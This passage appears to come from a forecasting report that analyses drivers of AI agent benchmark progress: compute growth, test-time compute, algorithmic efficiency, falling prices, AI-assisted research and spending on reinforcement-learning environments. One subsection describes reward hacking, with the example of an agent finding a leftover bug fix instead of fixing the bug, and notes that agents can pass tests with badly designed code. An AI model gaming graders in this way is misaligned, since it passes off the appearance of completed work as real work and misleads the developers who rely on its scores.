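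Developers may run out of money long before the S-curve flattens. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that most training stops well short of the plateau, where a simpler rule works: each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both formulas fitted the paper's data almost perfectly. In maths, they were also highly reliable when extended to as much as twice the compute used to fit them, but coding and planning results varied more because the training was noisy. A developer whose compute quadruples every year would pass that limit in about six months. The S-curve study also measured progress on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so neither formula directly predicts scores on a benchmark such as OSWorld.

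### What more compute at test time buys

Test-time compute is the computation an agent uses while working on a task. It has diminishing returns, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's OSWorld-Verified scores at three step limits show.

| Step limit | Score | Gain in log-odds per doubling of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42.9% | |
| 50 | 58.1% | 0.35 |
| 100 | 62.9% | 0.20 |

Steps are only a rough measure of compute, because an agent can stop early and later steps cost more as its history grows.

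Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, tested much larger budgets, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. They gave four agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, fourteen open-ended problems such as speeding up code. They compared the best solution an agent had found by each budget with solutions at other budgets, then converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings.

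They compared this progress with starting afresh many times and keeping the best attempt. If one group has *n* independent attempts and another has *m*, the best attempt is in the first group with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). The odds are therefore *n* to *m*, which is a rating difference of 400 × log₁₀(*n*/*m*). Making ten times as many attempts adds 400 points on any task.

All four agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens. Several at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing to work on a solution was better than starting again. At the largest budgets, every agent's overall gain had fallen below 400. On one packing problem, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions beat a single long session by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points. The best human contestants in programming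 competitions improved at an increasing rate over several days while the agents slowed down, and the humans eventually overtook the agents.

Like other pairwise ratings, these don't show whether a solution would pass a benchmark's grader. Liu and colleagues also always counted the agent's best solution, whereas on most benchmarks the agent has to choose which attempt to submit. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks. More attempts made it more likely that at least one was right, but the models lost much of this benefit because they often failed to identify a correct attempt.

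Longer attempts did not reliably help either. When an agent tried to finish, Li and colleagues told it to continue until it had used a set budget. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and agents sometimes failed tasks they had solved with a smaller budget. This test is harsher than raising a limit and letting the agent stop when it is ready, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The results are still a good reason not to extrapolate far from the early part of a test-time curve.

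The gain from a larger test-time budget is best treated as separate and limited. If a forecasting question allows unlimited spending, it might be reasonable to add 0.2 to 0.35 in log-odds for the first doubling beyond past budgets, and less for each doubling after that. This adjustment doesn't apply when the question fixes the budget.

### Spending and scores in 2025

*AI 2027* predicted both spending and benchmark scores, so it offers a simple test of whether the two rise in step. By the AI Futures Project's own grading, compute in 2025 grew mostly at the predicted pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. *AI 2027* also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. In log-odds, the predicted gain was 0.79 and the actual gain was 0.13.

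The record reached about 81% by the end of the year, a total gain of 0.5 in log-odds. Over roughly the same months, OSWorld's record rose from 38.1% to 72.6%, a gain of about 1.5. OSWorld's gain was three times as large for the same growth in compute, so a forecaster could not have predicted both gains from spending alone.

The shortfall on SWE-bench Verified could have several causes. The largest training run may not have grown, about half of OpenAI's compute was serving users, and much of the new capacity came too late to affect models released by the summer. One year of results on two benchmarks isn't enough to tell which explanation matters most, or to conclude that compute is unimportant, since scores might have risen even less without the growth in compute. But the results do show that spending growth can't replace a benchmark's own record of improvement in a forecast. Spending growth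 is more useful for helping to judge whether that improvement is likely to continue at the same rate.

### Will compute growth slow down?

Frontier developers cannot increase their share of the world's chips indefinitely. Anthropic and OpenAI probably had 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and high-speed memory as the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025.

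Power is another constraint. If OpenAI's data centres kept tripling their consumption every year, they would need about 17 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and 51 a year later, enough for around 40 million American homes. OpenAI forecasts gigawatts in the low double digits for 2027. Reaching 12 would require 2.5-fold growth each year. Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, but runs may stop lengthening around 2027.

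Anthropic has about $895 billion of spending commitments. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recover its investment. Its revenue is still growing very fast, but Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* reports that quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. If demand for its coding tools is close to saturation, Anthropic could struggle to meet its commitments.

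Developers have already ordered much of the next few years' compute. Anthropic can't cancel its contracts with Google and Amazon, worth at least $114.5 billion and $110 billion respectively, unless the supplier seriously breaks their terms. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and it expects more than $100 billion from its stock-market listing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

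However, these commitments do not guarantee that growth will continue at its recent pace. About $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within twelve months, which corresponds to annual growth of about 2.4-fold from the third quarter's spending. Fourfold growth from the same starting point would cost about $100 billion over that period. Payments may not exactly match the compute Anthropic uses, and it can still sign new contracts. But it can also leave its deal with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Compute will almost certainly keep growing through 2027, but growth could well slow from fourfold to between two- and threefold a year.

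### How a slowdown would affect agents

Whitfill and colleagues also estimated how much slower compute growth would delay agents' progress. Their model has three main assumptions:

1. An agent's time horizon depends on effective training compute, *h* = *F*(*A* × *C*), where *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Better algorithms come from compute spent on experiments, *E*, and may get harder to find as *A* rises. In the long run, *A* grows at a fixed multiple, *m*, of the growth rate of *E*.
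3. Training and experimental compute grow at the same rate.

If *F* is also a power law with exponent γ, which the Llama and Qwen results roughly support, then

growth rate of *h* = γ(1 + *m*) × growth rate of compute.

The growth rates here are continuous, so they are proportional to the logarithms of the yearly multiples. If compute's growth rate halves, the horizon's growth rate also halves, because slower compute growth reduces both training and the discovery of better algorithms.

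Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028. Agents would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay at 80% reliability would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If returns to compute also diminish, as the flattening in the data may indicate, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

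The second assumption is the weakest because it leaves out researchers' labour. Including human researchers hardly changes the result, since halving the growth rate of compute would still reduce the growth rate of the horizon by about 45%. Including AI agents that do research could change it much more. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has been doubling about every month. If agents can find better algorithms without much more experimental compute, the projected delays are too long.

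The model also underestimates recent progress. With γ at 0.45 and *m* separately estimated at 0.95, fourfold compute growth implies that the horizon doubles about every 206 days. This is close to METR's 196-day trend since 2019 but much slower than the 131-day trend since 2023, so something besides compute growth must have sped up progress. A forecaster can still use the model's proportional rule by starting from the recent trend and slowing it in proportion as compute growth slows. The table does this for a benchmark on which the best agent scores 50% today, assuming that the 131-day doubling time corresponds to fourfold compute growth.

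| Compute growth per year | Horizon doubling time | Score after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 131 days | 76% |
| 3-fold | 165 days | 71% |
| 2.5-fold | 198 days | 68% |
| 2-fold | 262 days | 64% |

Even if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold, the one-year forecast would drop by only 12 points. The true effect would probably be smaller, because the table assumes that the slowdown affects agents immediately, while new chips take at least two quarters to affect a released model. Slower compute growth therefore justifies at most a modest reduction in the forecast for a question that closes in 2027, but it matters much more for questions that close in 2029 or later.

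## Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Most researchers count better training data as part of it, so some prefer the name "software progress".

Effective compute combines physical compute with the efficiency of the methods that use it. If a developer has physical compute *C*, and its methods are *A* times as efficient as those of a reference date, its effective compute is *A* × *C*. A developer with the old methods would need that much physical compute for the same result. The yearly growth rates multiply in the same way:

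growth of effective compute = growth of physical compute × growth of efficiency.

If physical compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, or 144-fold over two years. On a logarithmic scale, the two contributions add (ln 4 + ln 3 = 1.39 + 1.10), so compute accounts for 56% of the growth and efficiency for 44%.

A forecaster can turn this into a rough score with two figures from earlier sections. The time horizon grows as training compute to the power 0.45, and each doubling of the horizon adds about 0.42 to the log-odds of the score. Twelvefold growth in effective compute over a year would therefore double the horizon 1.6 times and raise a score from 50% to 66%. Without any gain in efficiency, the score would reach 59%.

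### How researchers measure efficiency

The oldest method compares published models at the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. Researchers estimate how much less training compute later models needed to reach that loss. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used this method and found a threefold gain in efficiency each year, with a 95% interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Their estimate covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and excludes later stages such as the reinforcement learning that makes models useful as agents.

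Fixing capability instead brings in some of that later training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses capability estimates from many benchmarks and assumes that

capability = *k* · ln(*F*) + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* is the return on compute and *b* is the quality of the training recipe. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate *k* from families of models that share a recipe and differ mainly in size. Three Llama families gave an average of 0.168.
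2. Use that *k* to calculate *b* for the other models, and measure how fast *b* rises at the frontier. It rose by 0.297 a year.
3. Convert the rise into compute. A newer recipe reaches the same capability with exp(0.297/0.168) times less compute, which is about sixfold a year.

The frontier's capability rose by 0.55 a year, so better recipes contributed slightly more than half of the increase. But a small change in *k* greatly changes the estimated yearly gain, which is fourfold using Llama 2 alone (95% interval 1 to 10) and twentyfold using Llama 3.1 (7 to 50).

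Other researchers track the least training compute that reaches a given capability. Scher's median estimate from 2025 is that this compute falls 16-fold a year. This approach depends on very few models and can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240-million-fold over a year.

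Most of these estimates also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, accepts that this objection could be devastating to his work. His best guess for progress across all stages of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

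That interval is too wide to help much in forecasting a score for a particular date. If compute grows fourfold in a year, a score of 50% would rise to 64% at one end of the interval and 81% at the other. Extending a benchmark's own trend avoids much of this uncertainty, because past scores already reflect developers' efficiency gains.

### What falling prices measure

The best-supported figures are for the price of reaching a fixed score with a trained model. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this price falls 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

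In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated costs by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the token prices at the time. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their prices near cost. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, they attributed about a threefold yearly fall to algorithms.

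*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall, with the price at constant capability dropping about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. Zhu related posted prices per token to estimated capability across all the models on sale, whereas Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model at each score and count the tokens it uses. Zhu's index therefore includes expensive models that few buyers seeking the lowest price would choose, and it doesn't account for how many tokens a task takes.

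| Quantity | Source | Yearly improvement | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for a fixed loss | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Training compute for a fixed capability | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (range over model families) |
| Price of a fixed GPQA Diamond score | Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 (90%) |
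| Price of a fixed SWE-bench Verified score | Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 (90%) |
| Price of a fixed score, five benchmarks | Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | none given |
| Price per token at a fixed capability | Zhu | 1.7-fold | 1.1 to 2.4 (95%) |

The effective-compute formula should use the threefold figure, which measures training efficiency. The 13-fold figure describes the cost of running models, which also falls when chips get cheaper or sellers cut their margins. Combined with fourfold compute growth, it would make effective compute grow 52-fold a year and raise the one-year forecast from 66% to 75%. This mistake would be easy to miss because the 13-fold figure implies a horizon doubling time of 142 days, which is closer to METR's 131 than the 226 days implied by the threefold figure.

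Falling prices matter when a question limits spending, as the Remote Labor Index does, because an agent can then do more work within the same budget. But there is little evidence on how prices fall for agents' tasks. The five benchmarks behind the 13-fold figure, listed in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, cover maths, science questions, chess and other game puzzles. For SWE-bench Verified, the interval in the table includes a price increase. Zhu could not establish a fall in the price per completed task, but that analysis covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so it doesn't refute the faster decline.

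### Catching up and moving ahead

A developer can match an old score with little compute and still be unable to beat the record. The clearest case is distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. But someone must first train the larger model, so distillation does little to raise the record.

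The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given score fell by 66% a quarter just after a model first reached it, but by only 32% a quarter two years later, perhaps because the first company to get there can briefly charge a premium.

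Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimate that running the best available model on their three benchmarks became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Some of the gains in top scores therefore came from spending more per question. Among the models that gave the best value for money, GPQA Diamond scores rose by 1.30 in log-odds a year, but by only 0.68 when the cost of the run was held constant.

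Spending seems to explain less of the progress on agentic work. The same comparison for SWE-bench Verified gives 1.10 and 0.89, though from only 13 data points. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applied several cost limits to METR-style time horizons and found that the horizons doubled about every three months under each limit. Agents may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of each length, which would make the limits look less restrictive than they are. Even so, the result is fairly good evidence that developers have been making better agents as well as more expensive ones.

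The efficiency gain at the frontier is therefore the relevant one for forecasting a new record. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes closer to measuring this gain than the price studies do, because it excludes distilled models.

### A few large innovations or many small ones

The effective-compute formula assumes that efficiency grows independently of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that much of that growth comes from increasing compute. They tried to account for an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

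Researchers first removed innovations one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than half. The researchers then compared Transformers of different sizes with LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from needing 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target to needing 29 times less to reach a harder one.

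The switch to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain when extrapolated to 2023 training budgets. Chinchilla scaling, a later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data, gives another 3.7-fold gain. The other changes in the reconstruction multiply these gains by about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360-fold. Transformers and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

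If this is right, the measured rate of progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. Modern Transformers appear to gain 63% in efficiency every year relative to an LSTM, simply because developers train them with more compute, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold. Training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so a 63% annual gain implies that efficiency rises as compute to the power 0.35. If compute only doubled each year, the gain would fall to about 27%. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should then lower the efficiency term too, even if researchers keep having ideas at the same rate.

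The experiments are a weak basis for such a long extrapolation. The largest models had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that an earlier version of the work extended its results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The idea that algorithmic gains depend on scale also fits poorly with the past year, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. The forum comment *I don't think it helps support the idea that it's data* points out that the experiments measure loss on a pretraining dataset, which may miss gains that better data brings on actual tasks.

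Better data is the main rival explanation. Millidge made the case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. They warn that large models may benefit less from careful data filtering, and that better recipes also made very large training runs possible, a benefit that compute savings don't measure.

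Both sets of experiments show that the gains from different techniques overlap. The savings Patel and Han measured separately multiply to 44-fold, but moving from the 2019 combination to the 2025 one saved only about 15-fold in total, or 1.57-fold a year. In Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' tests, techniques whose individual gains multiply to 21.7-fold produced only a 7.9-fold gain together. Multiplying the savings that developers announce for each new technique would therefore greatly overstate progress.

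Neither experiment covers reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credit with much of the progress of the past two years. Millidge treats it as a partial exception to his argument about data because it needed algorithmic advances. But it also needed base models good enough to earn some reward by chance, which he attributes largely to data. The scale-dependence argument is a good reason to expect growth in compute and efficiency to slow together, but forecasters can't derive a reliable number for agents from it.

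### Pricing in the next breakthrough

Reasoning models are the most recent large innovation. Ho and Berg, in an estimate listed by Epoch AI, find that early reasoning models improved results on tests such as GPQA and MATH by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. A smooth trend can represent the average effect of such innovations, but it is a poor guide to progress in any one year.

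Suppose efficiency triples each year on average. If the growth comes from a dozen inventions a year that arrive at random and each raise efficiency by about 10%, a typical year brings a gain of between 2.2-fold and 4.4-fold. If it comes from a single ninefold invention every two years on average, the long-run trend is the same, but there is a 61% chance of no progress in a given year.

Actual progress probably lies between these cases. Large inventions are rare, but developers take a long time to exploit them. In the two years since the first reasoning models appeared, the record on the Epoch index has followed a nearly straight line. A straight line therefore describes progress between breakthroughs reasonably well, but it is little help in predicting when the next breakthrough will come.

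A rough base rate is the best starting point for estimating the chance of a large algorithmic innovation. Counting Transformers, Chinchilla scaling and reasoning models gives three in about fourteen years, or about a 20% chance in any one year. People chose these examples with hindsight, so the true rate could easily be half or twice as high. A tenfold gain in effective compute would add about 0.63 in log-odds, which would raise a forecast of 70% to 81%. A 20% chance of such a gain raises the average forecast by only about two percentage points. The forecaster should leave the median almost unchanged and extend the upper end of the range.

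The upper end of the forecast needs to be above 81%, because reasoning models also sped up later progress. A trend fitted to data from before and after 2024 already includes one breakthrough, so adding the full allowance for a breakthrough would count some of the same progress twice. The gains from reasoning could also run out before developers find another source of improvement, and scores would then fall below the recent trend.

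Benchmark data are only moderately reliable for detecting a breakthrough after it happens. In simulations, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but its method raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. On real data, it found a 1.95-fold acceleration starting in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning model, but this fell just short of its threshold. An alarm from this method is a reason to look for a cause, such as a new training method at several companies, before changing a forecast.

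### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI agents could speed up algorithmic progress. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and think the leading laboratories are best placed to track it. People outside those laboratories have mostly indirect evidence of this acceleration.

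*Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, argues that AI already automates a major part of AI research by writing code and tests, which speeds up everyone involved. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* examines the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI systems are credited with helping on four recent improvements in the contest, but people made the deeper advances that the piece describes, such as Muon, a new optimiser that cut training time by 21%.

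Faster coding need not mean equally fast progress. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If agents speed up a share *s* of the work by a factor of *k*, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Agents that did half the work a hundred times faster would only about double the overall pace, because the other half would take as long as before. That slow half may well be experiments that have to wait for chips.

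Direct assessments suggest that people still do much of the difficult work in AI research. In October 2026, Epoch AI answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI can automate AI research. A month later, it tested six models, including the two at the top of its index, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. According to Google's documentation, Gemini 4 Argon has not reached the company's thresholds for automating or accelerating machine-learning research. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives about a 30% chance that Google will report crossing at least one of these thresholds by late 2027.

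Benchmark trends don't yet show a separate acceleration due to AI assistance. Progress sped up in 2024, before agents could do much research, and at the start of September 2026 the frontier was slightly below the trend that began with the first reasoning models. AI assistance may have helped sustain that trend by making up for ideas getting harder to find. A forecast that extends the trend already includes this help, so only a further increase in assistance would justify raising the forecast.

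Even a large increase in the pace of research would have a limited effect within a year. If research suddenly went twice as fast, efficiency would grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the one-year forecast in the opening example would rise from 66% to 73%. The effect on a question closing in mid-2027 would be smaller, because new methods take months to reach a released model.

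## Investment in reinforcement-learning environments

Developers can direct spending on RL environments at particular kinds of work, such as fixing software or filing expenses, so this spending is a more specific input than compute or general algorithmic progress. A forecaster who knew what developers were buying might predict which benchmark scores will rise fastest. But the public spending figures are rough, and no one has measured how many points a given amount of spending adds to a score.

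### How an environment trains an agent

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers in 2026. In their account, an environment consists of the actions an agent can take and the surroundings in which it takes them, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task adds an instruction and a grader. One copied spreadsheet program can hold hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one. Training on a task has four steps:

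1. The agent receives the instruction, for example to make a table of revenue by region from raw data.
2. It attempts the task many times. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
3. The grader scores each attempt, perhaps by comparing the table with a reference solution.
4. The training algorithm updates the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to act as it did in the successful attempts.

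The update depends on differences between attempts' scores. In the simplest version, the learning signal for each attempt is its score minus the average score for that task. If 2 of 64 attempts succeed, the average is 0.03, so each success has a signal of +0.97 and each failure −0.03. If all 64 fail or all 64 succeed, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

Several interviewees wanted agents to pass a new task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If an agent's pass rate is *p*, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a pass rate of 2%, that chance is 73% with 64 attempts and 92% with 128. At 0.1%, it is only 6% and 12%, so most of the computing is wasted. A task that agents always fail might also be impossible, and the developer may have to pay a person to find out.

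Good training sets contain tasks of varied difficulty, because practice on easier tasks can help agents learn harder ones. Developers might drop a task once agents pass it about 70% of the time. This gives forecasters reason to expect progress on a task to be slow until agents occasionally succeed at it, and faster after that. It also means developers must keep buying harder tasks as their models improve.

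### Prices and spending in 2026

Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees who discussed prices said a task costs $200 to $2,000, with rare cases reaching $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four to five. Mechanize, a startup that sells coding environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute per task during training. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this estimate, which suggests that training on cheap, poor tasks wastes expensive compute.

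The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. No reliable public figure exists for what Anthropic or the industry actually spent. willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* puts spending on outside data suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year. *Feeding the machine* cites investors and industry insiders who estimate more than $10 billion in a year, mostly from about five companies. 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, an account of a discussion at the research firm SemiAnalysis, also puts laboratories' data budgets for 2026 at more than $10 billion.

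Suppliers' revenues make totals of this size plausible. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) reports that by July annualised revenue was above $1 billion at each of Mercor, Surge and Handshake, and about $100 million at several environment companies barely a year old. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that Mercor's annualised revenue doubled to $2 billion in four months. Some of that growth came from customers other than the leading AI developers, and some of the suppliers' earlier growth replaced business at Scale AI, which lost several large customers after Meta invested in it.

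These figures cover training data of all kinds, including expert-written answers and human grading. So does the roughly $500 million that Chinese developers spend with American suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that there is no separate estimate for environments. The closest to one for American companies is a report, repeated in tomwong001's *The data industry is still immature*, that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on environments, and over $1 million on some individual ones. If that is right, Anthropic may have spent less than the $1 billion it discussed.

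Revenue figures also exclude the environments that developers build themselves. In May 2026, Meta announced that about 3,000 of its engineers would make RL tasks and environments full-time. Such a team would cost $1.2 billion a year if Meta paid each engineer $400,000, as Mechanize does.

### Which limit binds

The table shows how many tasks a developer could buy with $1 billion at each price. The two lower prices are the ends of Barber and Denain's range. By July, Kan and colleagues were reporting that developers would pay more than $5,000 for a decent coding task, and 许 reports five-figure prices for the best software tasks.

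| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Compute to train on them, at $2,400 each |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5 million | $12 billion |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | $1.2 billion |
| $5,000 | 200,000 | $480 million |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | $240 million |

When tasks are cheap, compute limits how many a developer can train on. Training on five million cheap tasks would cost roughly twice what Anthropic spent on research and internal compute in the first half of 2026, going by Tom's Hardware's estimate. Developers may also buy a task once and reuse it for later models, paying for compute each time.

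The number of people who can make hard tasks limits the supply of those tasks. Mechanize expects each engineer to produce one good task a week. At that rate, 200,000 tasks would take about 4,000 engineers a year, and Meta's 3,000 engineers could make 150,000 in the same time. The compute would cost less than the tasks, although the $2,400 estimate may be too low for long tasks. A founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that the company could earn more if it produced tasks faster at the required quality. willdepue likewise argues that developers are running short of hard tasks.

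Hard tasks matter most at the frontier, because the best agents already pass the easy ones. A shortage of good tasks, more than a shortage of money, therefore probably limits how much environment spending can raise record scores. Anthropic's compute spending alone reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is several times the estimates of the whole industry's data spending.

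### Reward hacking and quality control

An agent can sometimes get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In a coding environment, it might find the fix for a bug in a later version of the project that the builders forgot to remove. Training then rewards the agent for looking up the answer instead of fixing the bug. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important measure of quality, even though newer models reward hack less. One founder said making a grader robust takes many rounds of testing.

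Cheap, low-quality tasks can cost more than expensive ones once compute is included. If training uses $2,400 of compute per task, and a developer discovers only after training that half of a batch of $200 tasks are unusable, each usable task costs (200 + 2,400)/0.5 = $5,200. If 90% of a batch of $2,000 tasks are usable, each usable task costs (2,000 + 2,400)/0.9, or about $4,900.

Software can produce coding tasks in bulk, but most candidates fail basic checks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes SWE-rebench, an automated process that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and kept 21,336, or about 5%. For each task, at least one test had to fail before the original programmer's fix, and all the failing tests had to pass afterwards. These checks only show that the tests can detect the fix, and an agent can still pass the tests with badly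 designed code. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on a similar number of GitHub tasks, 24,667. Developers can make more tasks by adding bugs to working code.

Office work is harder to grade because it often has no single right answer. A person or a language model usually grades it against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Kan and colleagues also argue that experts who have to invent difficult tasks from scratch tend to produce contrived ones. One task in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, has more than 1,000 words of instructions for writing an itinerary. In a real office, much of the difficulty would be collecting those details from emails and messages. Meta has started recording its employees' screens partly to get more realistic tasks.

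Quality also varies widely between suppliers. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many website copies are buggy and useless because their makers carelessly had AI write them. Chinese developers often prefer to build their own environments for similar reasons, according to tomwong001. Founders said that supervising contractors and checking their work were harder than finding experts.

Growth in spending can overstate growth in useful training. If a developer doubles its budget while the price of a suitable task rises to 2.5 times its earlier level, it buys 20% fewer tasks. A model may learn more from each task if the tasks are harder, but spending figures don't measure how much more.

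### Why spending on environments may predict agents' scores

Kan and colleagues consider a good benchmark and a good RL environment roughly equivalent. Both need realistic tasks, a working simulation and a reliable grader. A coding environment can have the same format as SWE-bench Verified, with a broken project and hidden tests. Developers also increasingly want office tasks for training, such as filing an expense report, which is close to a workflow in OSWorld 2.0. Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for environments, has offered bounties for versions of well-known benchmarks. Training on a benchmark's own tasks would be contamination, but training on similar tasks can legitimately raise the score.

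Compute spending is less specific than spending on environments. A new data centre could serve customers or train a video model, while copies of office software are useful mainly for training agents to do office work. This training is part of post-training, the stages after a model has learned from its initial body of text. Post-training can have large effects. ChinaTalk attributes the improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 entirely to post-training because both share a base model. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so post-training drove its gains for 18 months. But these gains could also have come from better algorithms and more RL compute, so the examples don't show how much the environments contributed.

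Reinforcement-learning environments could help explain why OSWorld's record score rose three times as much in log-odds as SWE-bench Verified's in 2025. OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to train its ChatGPT Agent, and practice in clicking through websites could plausibly help with desktop tasks. At $20,000 each, even 900 copies would cost only $18 million. Computer use probably had more room for quick gains, so a purchase that small might have mattered more than a larger one for coding. A forecast based on total spending would have given the opposite ranking, because coding environments were already the most plentiful.

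Developers do not publish their spending by field, so forecasters can't fit a curve to it. Purchases can still help them judge whether scores on a benchmark will rise faster or slower than an agent's general capability. The founders whom Barber and Denain interviewed expected strong growth in office workflows and longer tasks. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 to help train and test agents on professional tasks. These expectations and the funding support a somewhat higher forecast for OSWorld 2.0 than the general index alone would give. They are weaker evidence about the Remote Labor Index, because many of its projects involve design and media work that is harder to grade automatically.

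### Transfer from training tasks to benchmarks

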